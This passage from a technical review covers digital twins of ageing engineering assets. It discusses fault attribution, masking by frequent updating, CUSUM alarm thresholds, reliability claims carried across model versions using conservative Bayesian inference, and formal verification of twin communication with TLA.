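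### Finding the cause

Engineers cannot distinguish a cracked girder from a slipped sensor mounting using one sensor alone. Adding a second sensor that works on a different principle is usually enough, because a crack should affect both sensors' readings and a slipped mounting should affect only one. Physical laws can serve the same purpose when they link the quantities that several sensors measure.

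In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) tried to trace sensor deviations to their causes in a simulated group of four oil wells with 15 instruments. Their twin checks twelve physical relations. For example, the flows from the wells must add up to the flow in the pipe they feed, and each well's flow must be consistent with its pressure drop. If one flowmeter drifts, only the relations that involve it fail. A classifier uses weather records and the pattern of failures to assign probabilities to a sensor fault, a weather effect and deliberate data manipulation.

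The physical relations contributed most to the system's performance. The full system averaged 0.82 on a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight, while a version without a twin averaged 0.58. At the main site, the system detected 91% of sensor faults, after a median of 7.3 hours. It named the cause correctly in 74% of these cases when the alarm sounded and in 79% six hours later. With manipulated data, the alarm came sooner, after a median of 1.7 hours, but the initial diagnosis was right only 42% of the time because the early evidence resembles an ordinary fault. Six hours later, the diagnosis was right 73% of the time.

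An operator therefore has reason to act on an alarm before knowing its cause. Under a plan approved in advance, the operator could suspend parameter updates as soon as an alarm sounds and resume them only when someone has established the cause.

The study did not include damage to the wells among the causes, so it does not test whether damage can be distinguished from other causes, the distinction that matters most for an ageing asset. It also deliberately made some simulated sensor faults and attacks nearly identical, so no classifier could have separated them reliably.

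Aljumaily and colleagues tested the system outside its operating envelope by moving it unchanged to a second simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. The score fell to 0.15, and false alarms rose to about one every two days. Refitting only the twin restored the score to 0.83, but this required 60 three-day records, or about six months of data, all from operation known to be normal. On a real asset, someone would have to establish that operation was normal throughout those six months.

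Temperature changes alone can look like damage. *SPECTRA* (Sharma and Bhowmik, 2026) cites the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, where environmental effects changed the bridge's vibration at least as much as damage did. A twin that includes temperature in its model can allow for this, at least within the range of temperatures in its data.

Corruption by earlier updates has received less attention. The nearest evidence comes from *CyPhERS* (2023), which describes a system for recognising faults and attacks in industrial equipment. Its model predicts normal behaviour from recent measurements, so an anomaly spoils the inputs for later predictions and the system recovers poorly afterwards. *CyPhERS* proposes replacing the measurements with the model's own predictions while an anomaly lasts. For a twin that updates its parameters, an operator can also run an archived version on recent readings. If the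 archived version predicts them better than the current one does, a bad update is a likely explanation.

### How updating can hide damage

Frequent updating can remove the very mismatch that would have raised an alarm, an effect known as masking. Suppose the girder twin's developers know that mountings slip, so they let the twin re-estimate the sensor's offset each month. Now a lasting change in the readings has two possible explanations, and the twin divides it between them in proportion to the variance it allows each one. If the offset may wander by 1 point a month and the damage by 0.3, the share that goes to damage is

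$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 8\%$$

When a crack reduces the girder's stiffness by 5 points, the twin attributes 0.4 points to damage and 4.6 to the sensor's offset. Within a year its predictions match the readings again, so the setting that protects the twin from a slipped mounting also hides the crack.

A twin without an adjustable offset still shows the damage, because its estimate rises. But the residuals (the differences between readings and predictions) shrink quickly. After a jump of 5 points, they average 5 points in the first month, 3.6 in the second and 2.6 in the third, by which time they are smaller than the sensor's noise. The owner therefore sees a higher estimate but little sign that the damage was sudden.

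*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) measured a similar effect in attack detectors for industrial control systems. A detector needs a reference for how large residuals normally are. An outdated reference can make normal operation look abnormal, while one that keeps updating can include data from an attack in progress and make the attack look normal. The study scored each detector by the probability that a moment under attack looks more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One detector scored 0.848 with a fixed reference, 0.709 with a rolling reference, and 0.920 with a guarded form of updating designed to limit how much an attack affects the reference.

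Across all the detectors, the average score was 0.751 when the reference was never updated, 0.759 when the guarded update was always applied, and 0.809 when the reference was updated only if a diagnosis recommended it. This supports updating selectively, although the study updated a statistical description of the residuals, not the physical parameters of a twin. *Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020), on a water purification plant, warns that an alarm threshold also soon adapts to a fault if it is based on too few recent residuals.

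The standard remedy for masking is to keep a frozen reference model beside the updating one. The operator uses the updating twin for the current estimate and compares the readings with the frozen model to look for change. The operator of the subsea battery would also run two twins, but would use the second to test software.

SPECTRA compares a structure's measured vibration with that of a model of the undamaged structure. The model receives the same loads as the real structure, and its stiffness varies only with temperature. SPECTRA raises an alarm when the two vibrations differ by more than a limit, other features of the signal also look unusual, and both conditions persist over several consecutive windows of data. In seven simulated cases, it detected every type of damage and gave no persistent false alarms, including in a case where only the operating conditions changed. However, the simulated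 structure and the reference model share the same basic equations, whereas a real structure would differ from its model even when healthy.

A frozen model also becomes outdated. If the girder's damage really does vary at random by 1 point a month around its average growth, a reference that ignores the readings will typically be off by 5 points after 25 months, even with no crack and no sensor fault. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns of persistent false alarms when normal operation changes and the model does not. It recommends suspending anomaly decisions while the model retrains, but the retrained model could then treat damage that began during the suspension as normal. The bridge owner would do better to renew the reference only after an inspection has established the girder's actual condition, which means paying for inspections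 as well as a second model.

### Residuals and the CUSUM test

An operator needs a rule for deciding when residuals have drifted. A limit on single residuals works for large jumps but misses small, lasting shifts. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. If $r_t$ is the residual divided by its normal standard deviation, the test for an upward shift is:

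$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

The allowance *k* is subtracted at every step, so the sum tends to return to zero under ordinary noise. A lasting shift larger than *k* makes the sum climb until it passes the threshold *h*.

Suppose the owner compares the girder's readings with a frozen reference that is accurate until the crack appears. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a 5-point jump raises their average to 1.67 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5, the sum rises by about 1.17 a month and passes a threshold of 4 in about four months. The choice of threshold trades false alarms against delay:

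| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms on one bridge | False alarms a year on 200 bridges | Average delay for a 5-point jump | Average delay for a 1.5-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 20 | 3 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 7 | 4 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 3 | 5 months | 38 months |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, but delays detection by a month for a large jump and around ten months for a small one. These figures also assume that successive errors are independent. If a hot summer pushes several readings in the same direction, false alarms will be more frequent.

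Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how fast the hazard develops. The corroding girder from the earlier example reaches its repair threshold in 10 months. The gap from a frozen reference grows by half a point a month, and a CUSUM with *h* = 4 raises the alarm after about eight months on average. That leaves the owner about two months to arrange the repair.

If the owner applies the same test to the updating twin's own residuals, the alarm takes more than two years. The twin's average residual settles at half a standard deviation, which equals the allowance *k*. Retuning the test for smaller shifts, with the same rate of false alarms, shortens the delay only to about two years, by which time the girder is far past the limit.

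More frequent readings would shorten the delay, but by less if successive errors are correlated, as they were on the bridge at Worms.

### A space habitat struck by an impact

In a space habitat, the time available may be minutes. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) studies a laboratory model of a lunar habitat at Purdue University. The habitat is designed to have a thick layer of lunar soil as insulation. Software simulates this layer in the laboratory, and chilled plates on the panels impose the temperatures it would produce. The hazard is a meteorite that removes part of the layer and lets the inside cool.

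The team fitted the thermal model of the physical structure to laboratory measurements and then fixed its parameters. In service, the twin estimates when an impact occurred behind each of nine panels and how much thickness the insulation lost there. It uses the equations for damaged insulation only if the estimated loss is positive and the estimated time falls within the current window of data. The probability that a panel's insulation is damaged is the share of posterior samples that meet both conditions.

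The first window contains three readings from each sensor. Later windows grow to twelve readings and then slide forward. Each window takes only its starting temperatures from an earlier window's predictions. The priors for damage are reset in each window and centred on no loss of thickness. Repeated updates therefore cannot reinforce a wrong damage estimate, but the priors also leave out any damage the twin has already found.

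Before the impact, the twin classified all nine panels correctly, both in simulation with the chosen settings and in the laboratory. In the laboratory test, panels 7, 8 and 9 were damaged. Accuracy dropped around the time of the impact, after which the twin classified eight of the nine panels correctly, missing only the damage to panel 8, where no sensor measured the inner surface.

In simulation, where sensors covered all the damaged panels, the twin classified every panel correctly until the last window, when accuracy fell. That window contained only readings from after the impact. Manikkan and colleagues consider updating unreliable by that stage and recommend resetting the twin once the habitat has recovered. A twin that uses only such recent readings can stop identifying damage that nobody has repaired.

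Sensor coverage mattered even more. When the simulated twin received only interior air temperature readings, it never detected the impact and continued to report that the habitat was intact.

In simulation, the first correct detections came 11 to 25 minutes after the impact, depending on how much data each window held. The team defined the critical point as the moment when an inner surface cools to −1 °C. With windows that started at four readings instead of three, the surface had already cooled that far by the time the third estimate after detection was available. Computation contributed to the delay, and each update in the laboratory test took two to seven minutes. The first laboratory forecast of the time remaining was too short, which is the safer error, and the 95% intervals of the next two contained the true value.

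These are good results for a hazard the designers anticipated. But the model allows only two states for a panel's insulation, intact or damaged by an impact. If a temperature sensor began to read low, the twin would have to treat the change as noise or as meteorite damage. Manikkan and colleagues also leave ageing to future work, so the twin cannot yet distinguish a sudden loss of insulation from years of gradual wear.

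### Reusing validation methods in service

A more general approach is to keep checking the model in service with the same methods engineers use to validate it beforehand. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, tested this on a roughly one-tenth-scale laboratory gantry crane that moves a small container. For each run, they compared the load's measured position, speed and swing with simulations, using five standard measures of error. They set the alarm threshold for each measure at its highest value in ten normal runs.

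The researchers wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane. They could not reproduce the wear consistently, so they left the crane unchanged and raised the maximum speed in the model by 2% to 20%. Some measures worked well. The average relative error in position crossed its threshold for changes of 2% or more, and the root mean square error in speed crossed its threshold for changes of 5% or more. The total normalised distance, which divides each error by the spread of the simulations, stayed around or below its threshold even for large changes.

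An earlier simulation of a different fault, a rope of the wrong length, had suggested that all five measures would work. Mertens and Denil think the difference may come from how they imitated the fault, because raising the maximum speed also changes the path that the controller plans. In any case, a developer can't assume that a measure validated on one fault in simulation will detect another on the real machine.

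Their thresholds are also less reliable than they may appear, because each is the highest value in only ten normal runs. If normal runs are alike, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding that value. A crane that made 100 moves a day would give about nine false alarms a day for each measure. More normal runs would give a better threshold, as long as the crane did not wear while the engineers collected them.

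Detection was more reliable than correction. After an alarm, the software refitted the maximum speed to the measurements. The true value was 0.282 metres a second, but the fitted values averaged 0.294, about 4% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.024. A single refit could easily be out by 8%, more than some of the errors that had triggered an alarm. Starting the search from a lower value improved the average to 0.279 and more than halved the standard deviation. A developer who lets a twin correct itself after every alarm needs to test the result, as the metal-printing study did, because the correction may make the twin worse.

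The comparison also does not identify the cause of an error. Mertens and Denil point out that a gust of wind could move the container and trigger the alarm, and their method could not attribute the error to the wind.

### When true values arrive late

On the crane, sensors measured the quantities of interest directly, so every run could be checked immediately. Many twins estimate quantities that no sensor measures, or forecast events months away. Chen and colleagues found little work on how to validate such a twin automatically while it operates.

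One obstacle to detecting drift is that a person has to determine some of the true values. If a twin classifies defects, someone may have to inspect the parts before anyone can calculate its accuracy, and the inspection may have to wait until the machine stops. Drift can go unnoticed in the meantime, and updating on incomplete feedback can add further errors.

Even when measurements are available, deciding how large an error should trigger an update is hard. Chen and colleagues note that a model's prediction error may be only weakly related to the whole system's performance, and that the appropriate threshold can change after each update. Readings taken in service also cover only the conditions the asset meets, and successive readings resemble each other. Checking very often makes the twin react to passing disturbances, while averaging over long periods can hide the start of a lasting change.

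Drift detectors help because many can work without true values. Some compare recent inputs with older ones and may give a warning before predictions deteriorate, though they can need a lot of data and respond slowly to gradual change. But a change in the inputs does not prove the twin has become unfit for its purpose. If more freight trains start to use the bridge, the detector may raise an alarm even though the twin predicts their effects well. When predictions get worse, a change in a physical parameter, a growing model discrepancy or an error in a learned component may explain the same data.

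*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) uses a simulated building that keeps the true state separate from the sensor readings, so researchers can measure how much a drifting sensor changes the controller's decisions and the conditions in the building. A developer could use such tests before deployment to find out which kinds of drift do harm and need fast detection.

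For twins already in service, Chen and colleagues suggest combining several indirect signs of drift, adding redundant sensors, and sometimes choosing operating actions partly for the information they provide. The bridge owner could fit a second type of sensor and run a train of known weight across the bridge each month. Neither measures the damage directly, but together they would give the owner twelve chances a year to catch a wrong estimate, instead of the one chance an annual load test provides.

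## How much earlier evidence still counts after an update

Each time the girder twin correctly predicts the effect of a test train, the bridge owner has a little more reason to trust it. This trust is separate from how certain the twin's estimates about the girder are, and one can rise while the other falls. After a hundred biased readings, the twin's estimate was wrong but had very little uncertainty, and an assessor who discovered this would have trusted the twin less. Assessors build confidence in the twin from its record, which is harder after an update because the record belongs to the earlier version.

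### What a record without failures shows

A demand is an occasion when a safety decision relies on the twin, for example when a signaller asks whether a heavy train may cross. The twin fails if it clears a train that it should have stopped. If it fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs a record so long that a twin at that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

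$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

Now suppose that a twin changes after every 100 demands and the assessor treats each version as new. The best claim that any version can support is

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The assessor can never claim a failure rate below about 3%, however many years the twin has been in service. On a line with ten heavy trains a day, that rate would mean about two wrong clearances a week.

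Real records are often weaker evidence than the number of demands would imply, because demands are rarely independent. The girder twin gets one reading a month, so if 300 heavy trains cross in a month, all 300 crossings depend on much the same estimate. About 30,000 crossings then amount to only 100 separate tests, which again support a claim of 3%, even if nobody changes the model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that under the most cautious beliefs about correlation, a growing run of successes can eventually reduce confidence. A system that is not quite good enough could also produce such a run if its results were strongly correlated.

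Someone also has to know that each of the twin's answers was right. A girder loaded slightly over its limit will usually hold, so a safe crossing does not prove that the twin was correct to allow it.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how quickly this arithmetic becomes impractical. Their example starts with an observer who has no opinion about a program's failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is

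$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours, roughly the level that civil aviation requires for catastrophic failures, must first see the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

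A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one command and control system, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and each later fix improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that only a long run after the fix can give high confidence that it did no harm, but a twin that changes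 every 100 demands never runs that long between changes.

Civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice for software without requiring a demonstrated failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The 1 in 10,000 used here is therefore already ambitious.

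### Full credit and no credit

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, reject both keeping all the old evidence and discarding it when a system changes. Assessors often do one or the other, which the paper calls an "all-or-nothing" treatment.

Under IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. If an update moves the girder twin's growth rate from 1.00 to 1.01 points a month, it would be odd to treat the updated twin as if it had no operating history.

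Giving earlier evidence full credit also fails, because a low average failure rate doesn't rule out a high one in the current version. Suppose 300 versions of a twin each handle 100 demands without a failure. The combined record of 30,000 demands supports the claim that the versions' average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 demands. But it is also consistent, though barely, with 299 perfect versions and one that fails 3% of the time, and the assessor can't tell whether that one is now in use.

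The old demands may also have been easier. A twin can hardly make a dangerous mistake about a girder that has lost 5% of its stiffness when the limit is 20%. Thousands of correct answers about such a girder are weak evidence that the twin can distinguish a 19% loss from a 21% loss. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform that had worked on Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it, and the first Ariane 5 was destroyed as a result.

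### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who wants to give old evidence partial credit can apply Bayes' rule to the twin's unknown failure probability. This ordinarily requires a complete prior distribution for that probability, which nobody can justify in detail. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that needs much less prior information.

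The assessor first chooses the claim to support, then states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many prior distributions will fit those beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after accounting for the observed record, so the result is a lower bound for every prior that fits.

The standard example is self-driving cars. US drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and a developer wants 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A conventional calculation like the one above requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Suppose the developer can justify 90% prior confidence that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than this target.

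The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly a hundred times safer, the least favourable value the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the target rate. A car there would fail to meet the claim, but by so little that road testing would take longest to expose it. With *p* as the target rate and *ε* as the rate a hundred times lower, the confidence after *n* miles is:

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

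Confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, the figure given for this case in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). The prior belief reduces the testing needed by three-quarters.

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the twin's failure rate is no higher than 1 in a million demands needs about 7,550 failure-free demands to reach 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If a version is replaced after 100 failure-free demands, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound rises only from 90% to 90.1%, so it still depends almost entirely on the prior.

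### Moving evidence from the old version to the new

To use the old version's record, the assessor needs a belief that connects the two versions. Usually this is a stated level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out the implications of this belief in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

In one case, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new version is about 11%, because it might always fail if either belief is wrong. This figure falls to 0.51% after ten demands without a failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000. The same formula gives about 0.14% after 100. These are expected values, not 95% bounds, but a short-lived version does benefit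 from its predecessor's record.

However, the figure never falls below 0.1%, because the stated beliefs allow for the old version being no better than 1 in 1,000 and the new version being no better than the old. An assessor who wants a stronger claim first needs stronger evidence about the old version.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Doing so gives optimistic results. In one of their examples, after 100,000 demands without a failure, it gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the true worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. This can happen because the update may have reduced high failure rates, which testing would soon expose, to moderate ones that take much longer to find. The new version would then be no worse than the old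 one, but a record without failures would be weaker evidence that it is reliable.

Salako and colleagues studied how much testing of the new version the old version's record can replace. The table applies one of their formulas to the twin. The assessor is 90% sure that each version fails at most once in a million demands, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The goal is 95% confidence that the new version fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

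| Demands without failure on the old version | Demands needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| Old version left out of the calculation | 7,550 |
| 1,000 | 7,640 |
| 10,000 | 4,390 |
| 46,000 | 1,690 |
| 100,000 | 2,130 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,200 |

A good record for the old version can remove more than three-quarters of the testing the new version needs, but beyond about 46,000 demands without failure, further success makes the new one harder to approve. The assessor allows a 5% chance that the new version is worse. The worst-case prior puts this 5% on the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. Each further success is evidence that the old version is almost perfect, so this case gets more weight.

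Nothing the assessor stated rules out such a belief, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not normally support it. They treat an absurd result like this as a reason to look for mistakes in the stated beliefs or evidence that the assessor left out.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the approach to a car that stays the same while the seasons change. Weather and traffic data show that adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes to future work. For an ageing asset, the assumption that later conditions are no worse is often wrong, because next year the girder will be closer to its limit than it is this year.

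Doubts also accumulate when updates are frequent. If an assessor is 99% sure that each version is no worse than the one before, the 1% doubts could add up to 20% after 20 updates. After 100 updates, the assessor can guarantee nothing about how the latest version compares with the first. Engineers should therefore compare each new version directly with the last one that has a long record, just as a change control plan should measure changes from the approved version.

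### Extending trust a little at a time

An operator may not need to know the failure rate if it can show that the next period will probably be safe. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much support past operation can give that claim. The assessor states a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and the method assumes the worst case for the rest of the prior distribution.

With a prior probability of 92%, a record without accidents supports 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be free of accidents. After 1,000 safe demands, the operator could approve the next 5,000, then use the longer record to approve more. With a prior of 50%, 1,000 safe demands support only another 200. A growing fleet accumulates operation faster, so the same record covers less time. If an operator adds vehicles at a constant rate, a year without accidents covers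 about 1.45 more years at the 92% prior, instead of five.

This approach suits the cautious introduction of a twin on a few bridges, but it assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues consider it usable across upgrades if there is convincing evidence that no change reduces safety. A single accident removes all the confidence built up this way. For complex systems, which nobody can claim are very likely to be free of faults, they suggest a prior belief in a very low failure rate. That prior limits how good the prediction can become.

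### Showing that a new version is no worse

All these results depend on a belief about the update. For software in general, Salako and colleagues suggest basing this belief on how often similar changes have made things worse. A twin gives engineers more options, because they can store its inputs and rerun any version on them.

Regression tests repeat the checks that the previous version passed, so they can show that an update has not brought back a known fault. Replaying years of sensor readings is a stronger test, because a computer can rerun thousands of past decisions quickly. But a replay can show whether the new version is right only in cases where someone established the true condition, for example by a load test. Success also proves little if the developer used the same readings to fit the update.

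Parallel running needs less knowledge of the truth. The old version keeps making the decisions while the new one receives the same data, and engineers record where they differ. The new version can make a dangerous error only where the old one also makes it, or where the new one clears a train that the old one would have stopped. If *d* is the probability of that kind of disagreement, then:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

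Engineers can estimate *d* without inspecting the girder and need to investigate only the disagreements. But to show with 95% confidence that *d* is below 1 in 10,000, they again need 29,956 independent demands without such a disagreement. Replayed readings can supply some of these demands if they represent the conditions the twin will face. The formula also requires the old version's failure rate on the girder as it is now. If the owner is updating the twin because the girder has changed, the old record may no longer give that rate.

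A limit on changed outputs can remove *d* altogether. Suppose the signaller clears a heavy train only if both the old and new versions allow it. The pair can then make a dangerous error only when the old version makes it too, so the old version's record still applies as long as the girder and its traffic stay comparable. Salako and colleagues use the same reasoning for a system that gains an extra safety monitor, but they keep a small doubt because such additions have occasionally made systems less safe. Requiring both versions to agree also stops more trains. If every update adds another version that can refuse, a single version that overestimates the damage will keep the bridge restricted until someone retires it.

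A comparison of average accuracy, like the one in the metal-printing study, gives weaker support, because an average can hide rare but dangerous errors.

### Rare failures and incomplete logs

The records so far have contained no failures. Results in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) suggest that a single failure would greatly weaken a twin's record as evidence. If the assessor who needed 7,550 demands is also sure that no version fails less often than once in 10 million demands, one failure raises the total needed to about 77,000.

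That calculation treats all failures alike. A twin can fail by stopping a train that could safely cross or by clearing a train when crossing is unsafe. Suppose the logged failure was a wrong clearance, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the combined rate of both errors. The worst prior can then give a good twin a wrong-clearance rate close to zero. Confidence falls to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. For confidence to recover, the assessor needs evidence for a minimum rate of each type of error.

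If the log records only "one failure", the calculation gives a finite recovery time, even though the detailed log would rule out recovery under the same beliefs. Salako and Muhammad conclude that vague data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor uses them cautiously. An operator should therefore record the version, inputs and type of each failure, and keep enough data to establish the correct answer later.

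The whole safety argument may also be wrong, and as with a flawed model, a modest doubt about it can account for nearly all of the risk. In an example from slides by Strigini (2025), the argument supports an accident risk of 1 in 10 million per mission, but a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 raises the total to about 1 in 1,000. Strigini recommends looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one failed. If other facts limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 when the main claim fails, the total falls to about 1 in 100,000. For a twin, an independent strain limit or a fixed inspection date could support such a claim, since a bad update would not affect either.

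### Evidence about the quality of updates

Critics can reply that conservative inference only replaces the need to justify a complete prior with the need to justify 90% or 95% confidence that an update did no harm. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no case where anyone has put a number on this belief, although informal versions of it are common in industry.

A history of good updates helps, but slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, for an observer who began with no opinion. The probability that it succeeds next time is

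$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Applied to updates, this gives 95% confidence after 18 successes and 99% after 98. An operator that updates 200 twins every month would have 98 updates within weeks, which few other software developers could match. But an update counts as a success only if someone has established that it left the twin no worse than before. One unsuspected fault could also affect all the twins if they share updating software.

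An assessor often doesn't need a precise figure for their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the earlier case, that figure was 90%. If it falls to 50%, the worst-case failure probability after 1,000 demands rises only from 0.104% to 0.129%, but after 100 demands it rises from 0.14% to 0.39%. Testing therefore makes up for weak confidence in the update only if the version stays in use long enough.

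Of the four approaches, approving fixed versions therefore benefits most. If 200 aircraft share a version of the twin and each flies five times a day, they produce 30,000 demands in a month. An airline that revises the twin every quarter could then support a claim of 1 in 10,000, provided that the demands are close to independent and someone checks the answers. A single bridge with ten heavy trains a day would take more than eight years to produce as many demands, even if every crossing counted as a separate test.

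Much of the evidence from earlier versions can still count if limits approved in advance allow only updates that make the twin more cautious, or require a long comparison with the approved version. Continuous assurance supplies the failure counts and reopens claims that an update undermines, but it cannot increase the number of demands a version has handled. The twin's own probabilities add nothing to the assessor's count until someone checks them against the asset.

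## What can be proved about the updating process

A twin that changes every few weeks rarely keeps one version long enough to build up a track record. If nobody can check each version thoroughly, an alternative is to check the process that produces the versions, as the FAA's roadmap also suggests.

A proof suits this purpose because it can cover versions that do not exist yet. In the earlier example, the girder twin had to reflect at least 75% of a sudden jump in damage within five readings. Its gain *K* settles at a value that depends only on two assumed figures, the monthly variation in damage $\sigma_d$ and the sensor noise $\sigma_s$:

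$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\sigma_s}\right)^2$$

The twin meets the requirement whenever *K* is at least 0.242, which is equivalent to a ratio $\sigma_d/\sigma_s$ of at least 0.278. The original figures of 1 and 3 points give a ratio of 0.333, so they pass. The combination of 0.85 and 3.5, which failed earlier, has a ratio of only 0.243. Software can check this one number after each update, and an authority could approve the limit once for all later versions with the same structure.

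Few properties of a twin can be proved in a line of algebra. For the rest, engineers can divide the updating process into the exchange of data between asset and twin, the inference code that turns data into a posterior, and the decisions based on the posterior.

### Messages between the asset and the twin

Even a perfect filter gives a wrong answer if it counts the same reading twice. After one reading of 16%, the girder twin estimates the loss at 13.84% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and gives a 0.51% chance that the loss exceeds 20%. If the network delivers that reading again and the twin treats it as new, the estimate rises to 14.7% and the standard deviation falls to 1.9 points. The stated chance that the loss exceeds 20% falls by more than half, to 0.23%, although the twin has no new information about the girder.

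In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues look for communication faults in a twin of the unmanned aircraft with the damaged wing. The twin's software runs on the ground and exchanges readings and commands with the aircraft over Bluetooth, so messages can arrive late or in the wrong order.

The Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA) is a mathematical language for describing what a system may do over time. Amazon Web Services has used it to check distributed software. A TLA specification of a twin has three parts, all of which must hold:

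$$\text{Twin} = I \land N \land F$$

*I* lists the permitted starting states, and *N* lists the permitted steps from one state to the next. *F* contains fairness assumptions, which rule out behaviour such as ignoring a waiting message for ever.

Model checking is an automated search through everything the specification permits. The program begins with each starting state, takes every possible next step, and continues until it finds no new states. If a required property is violated, it prints the steps that led there. The model checker covers every order in which the messages could arrive, within the limits the engineers set, whereas a simulation follows one sequence of events at a time.

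The search needs a finite number of states, so Huang and colleagues replace measurements with whole numbers and probabilities with lists of possible outcomes. For example, after an aggressive manoeuvre with healthy readings, the twin's estimate of structural health may stay the same or fall by up to three levels. This suits a twin that updates its parameters, because the proof remains valid for any version whose outputs stay on the list. But the proof involves no Bayesian calculation, and other evidence has to show that the real outputs stay on the list.

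Engineers check two sorts of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Huang and colleagues propose one liveness property for all digital twins, that the digital state *D* eventually comes within a tolerance *ε* of the physical state *S*:

$$\Diamond\,\big(\text{dist}(D, S) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

The diamond means "eventually". This requirement is weak, because a twin that matches the aircraft at take-off and then drifts away satisfies it. A stronger version would require the twin to come back within tolerance whenever it drifts out.

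Huang and colleagues think even the weaker property is often infeasible to check directly, so they derive it from smaller properties. The inputs to each update must come from about the same time, and an old reading must not overwrite a newer one. When estimated health is at or below a threshold, the twin must command a gentle manoeuvre. If a command is out of date when it reaches the aircraft, the aircraft must use a default manoeuvre instead.

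One property required each command the aircraft carries out to be newer than the last. The model checker found a short sequence that violated it, in which the aircraft carried out a default command, then received and carried out a second command with the same timestamp. The specification had no rule for checking the time of an incoming command, so Huang and colleagues added one.

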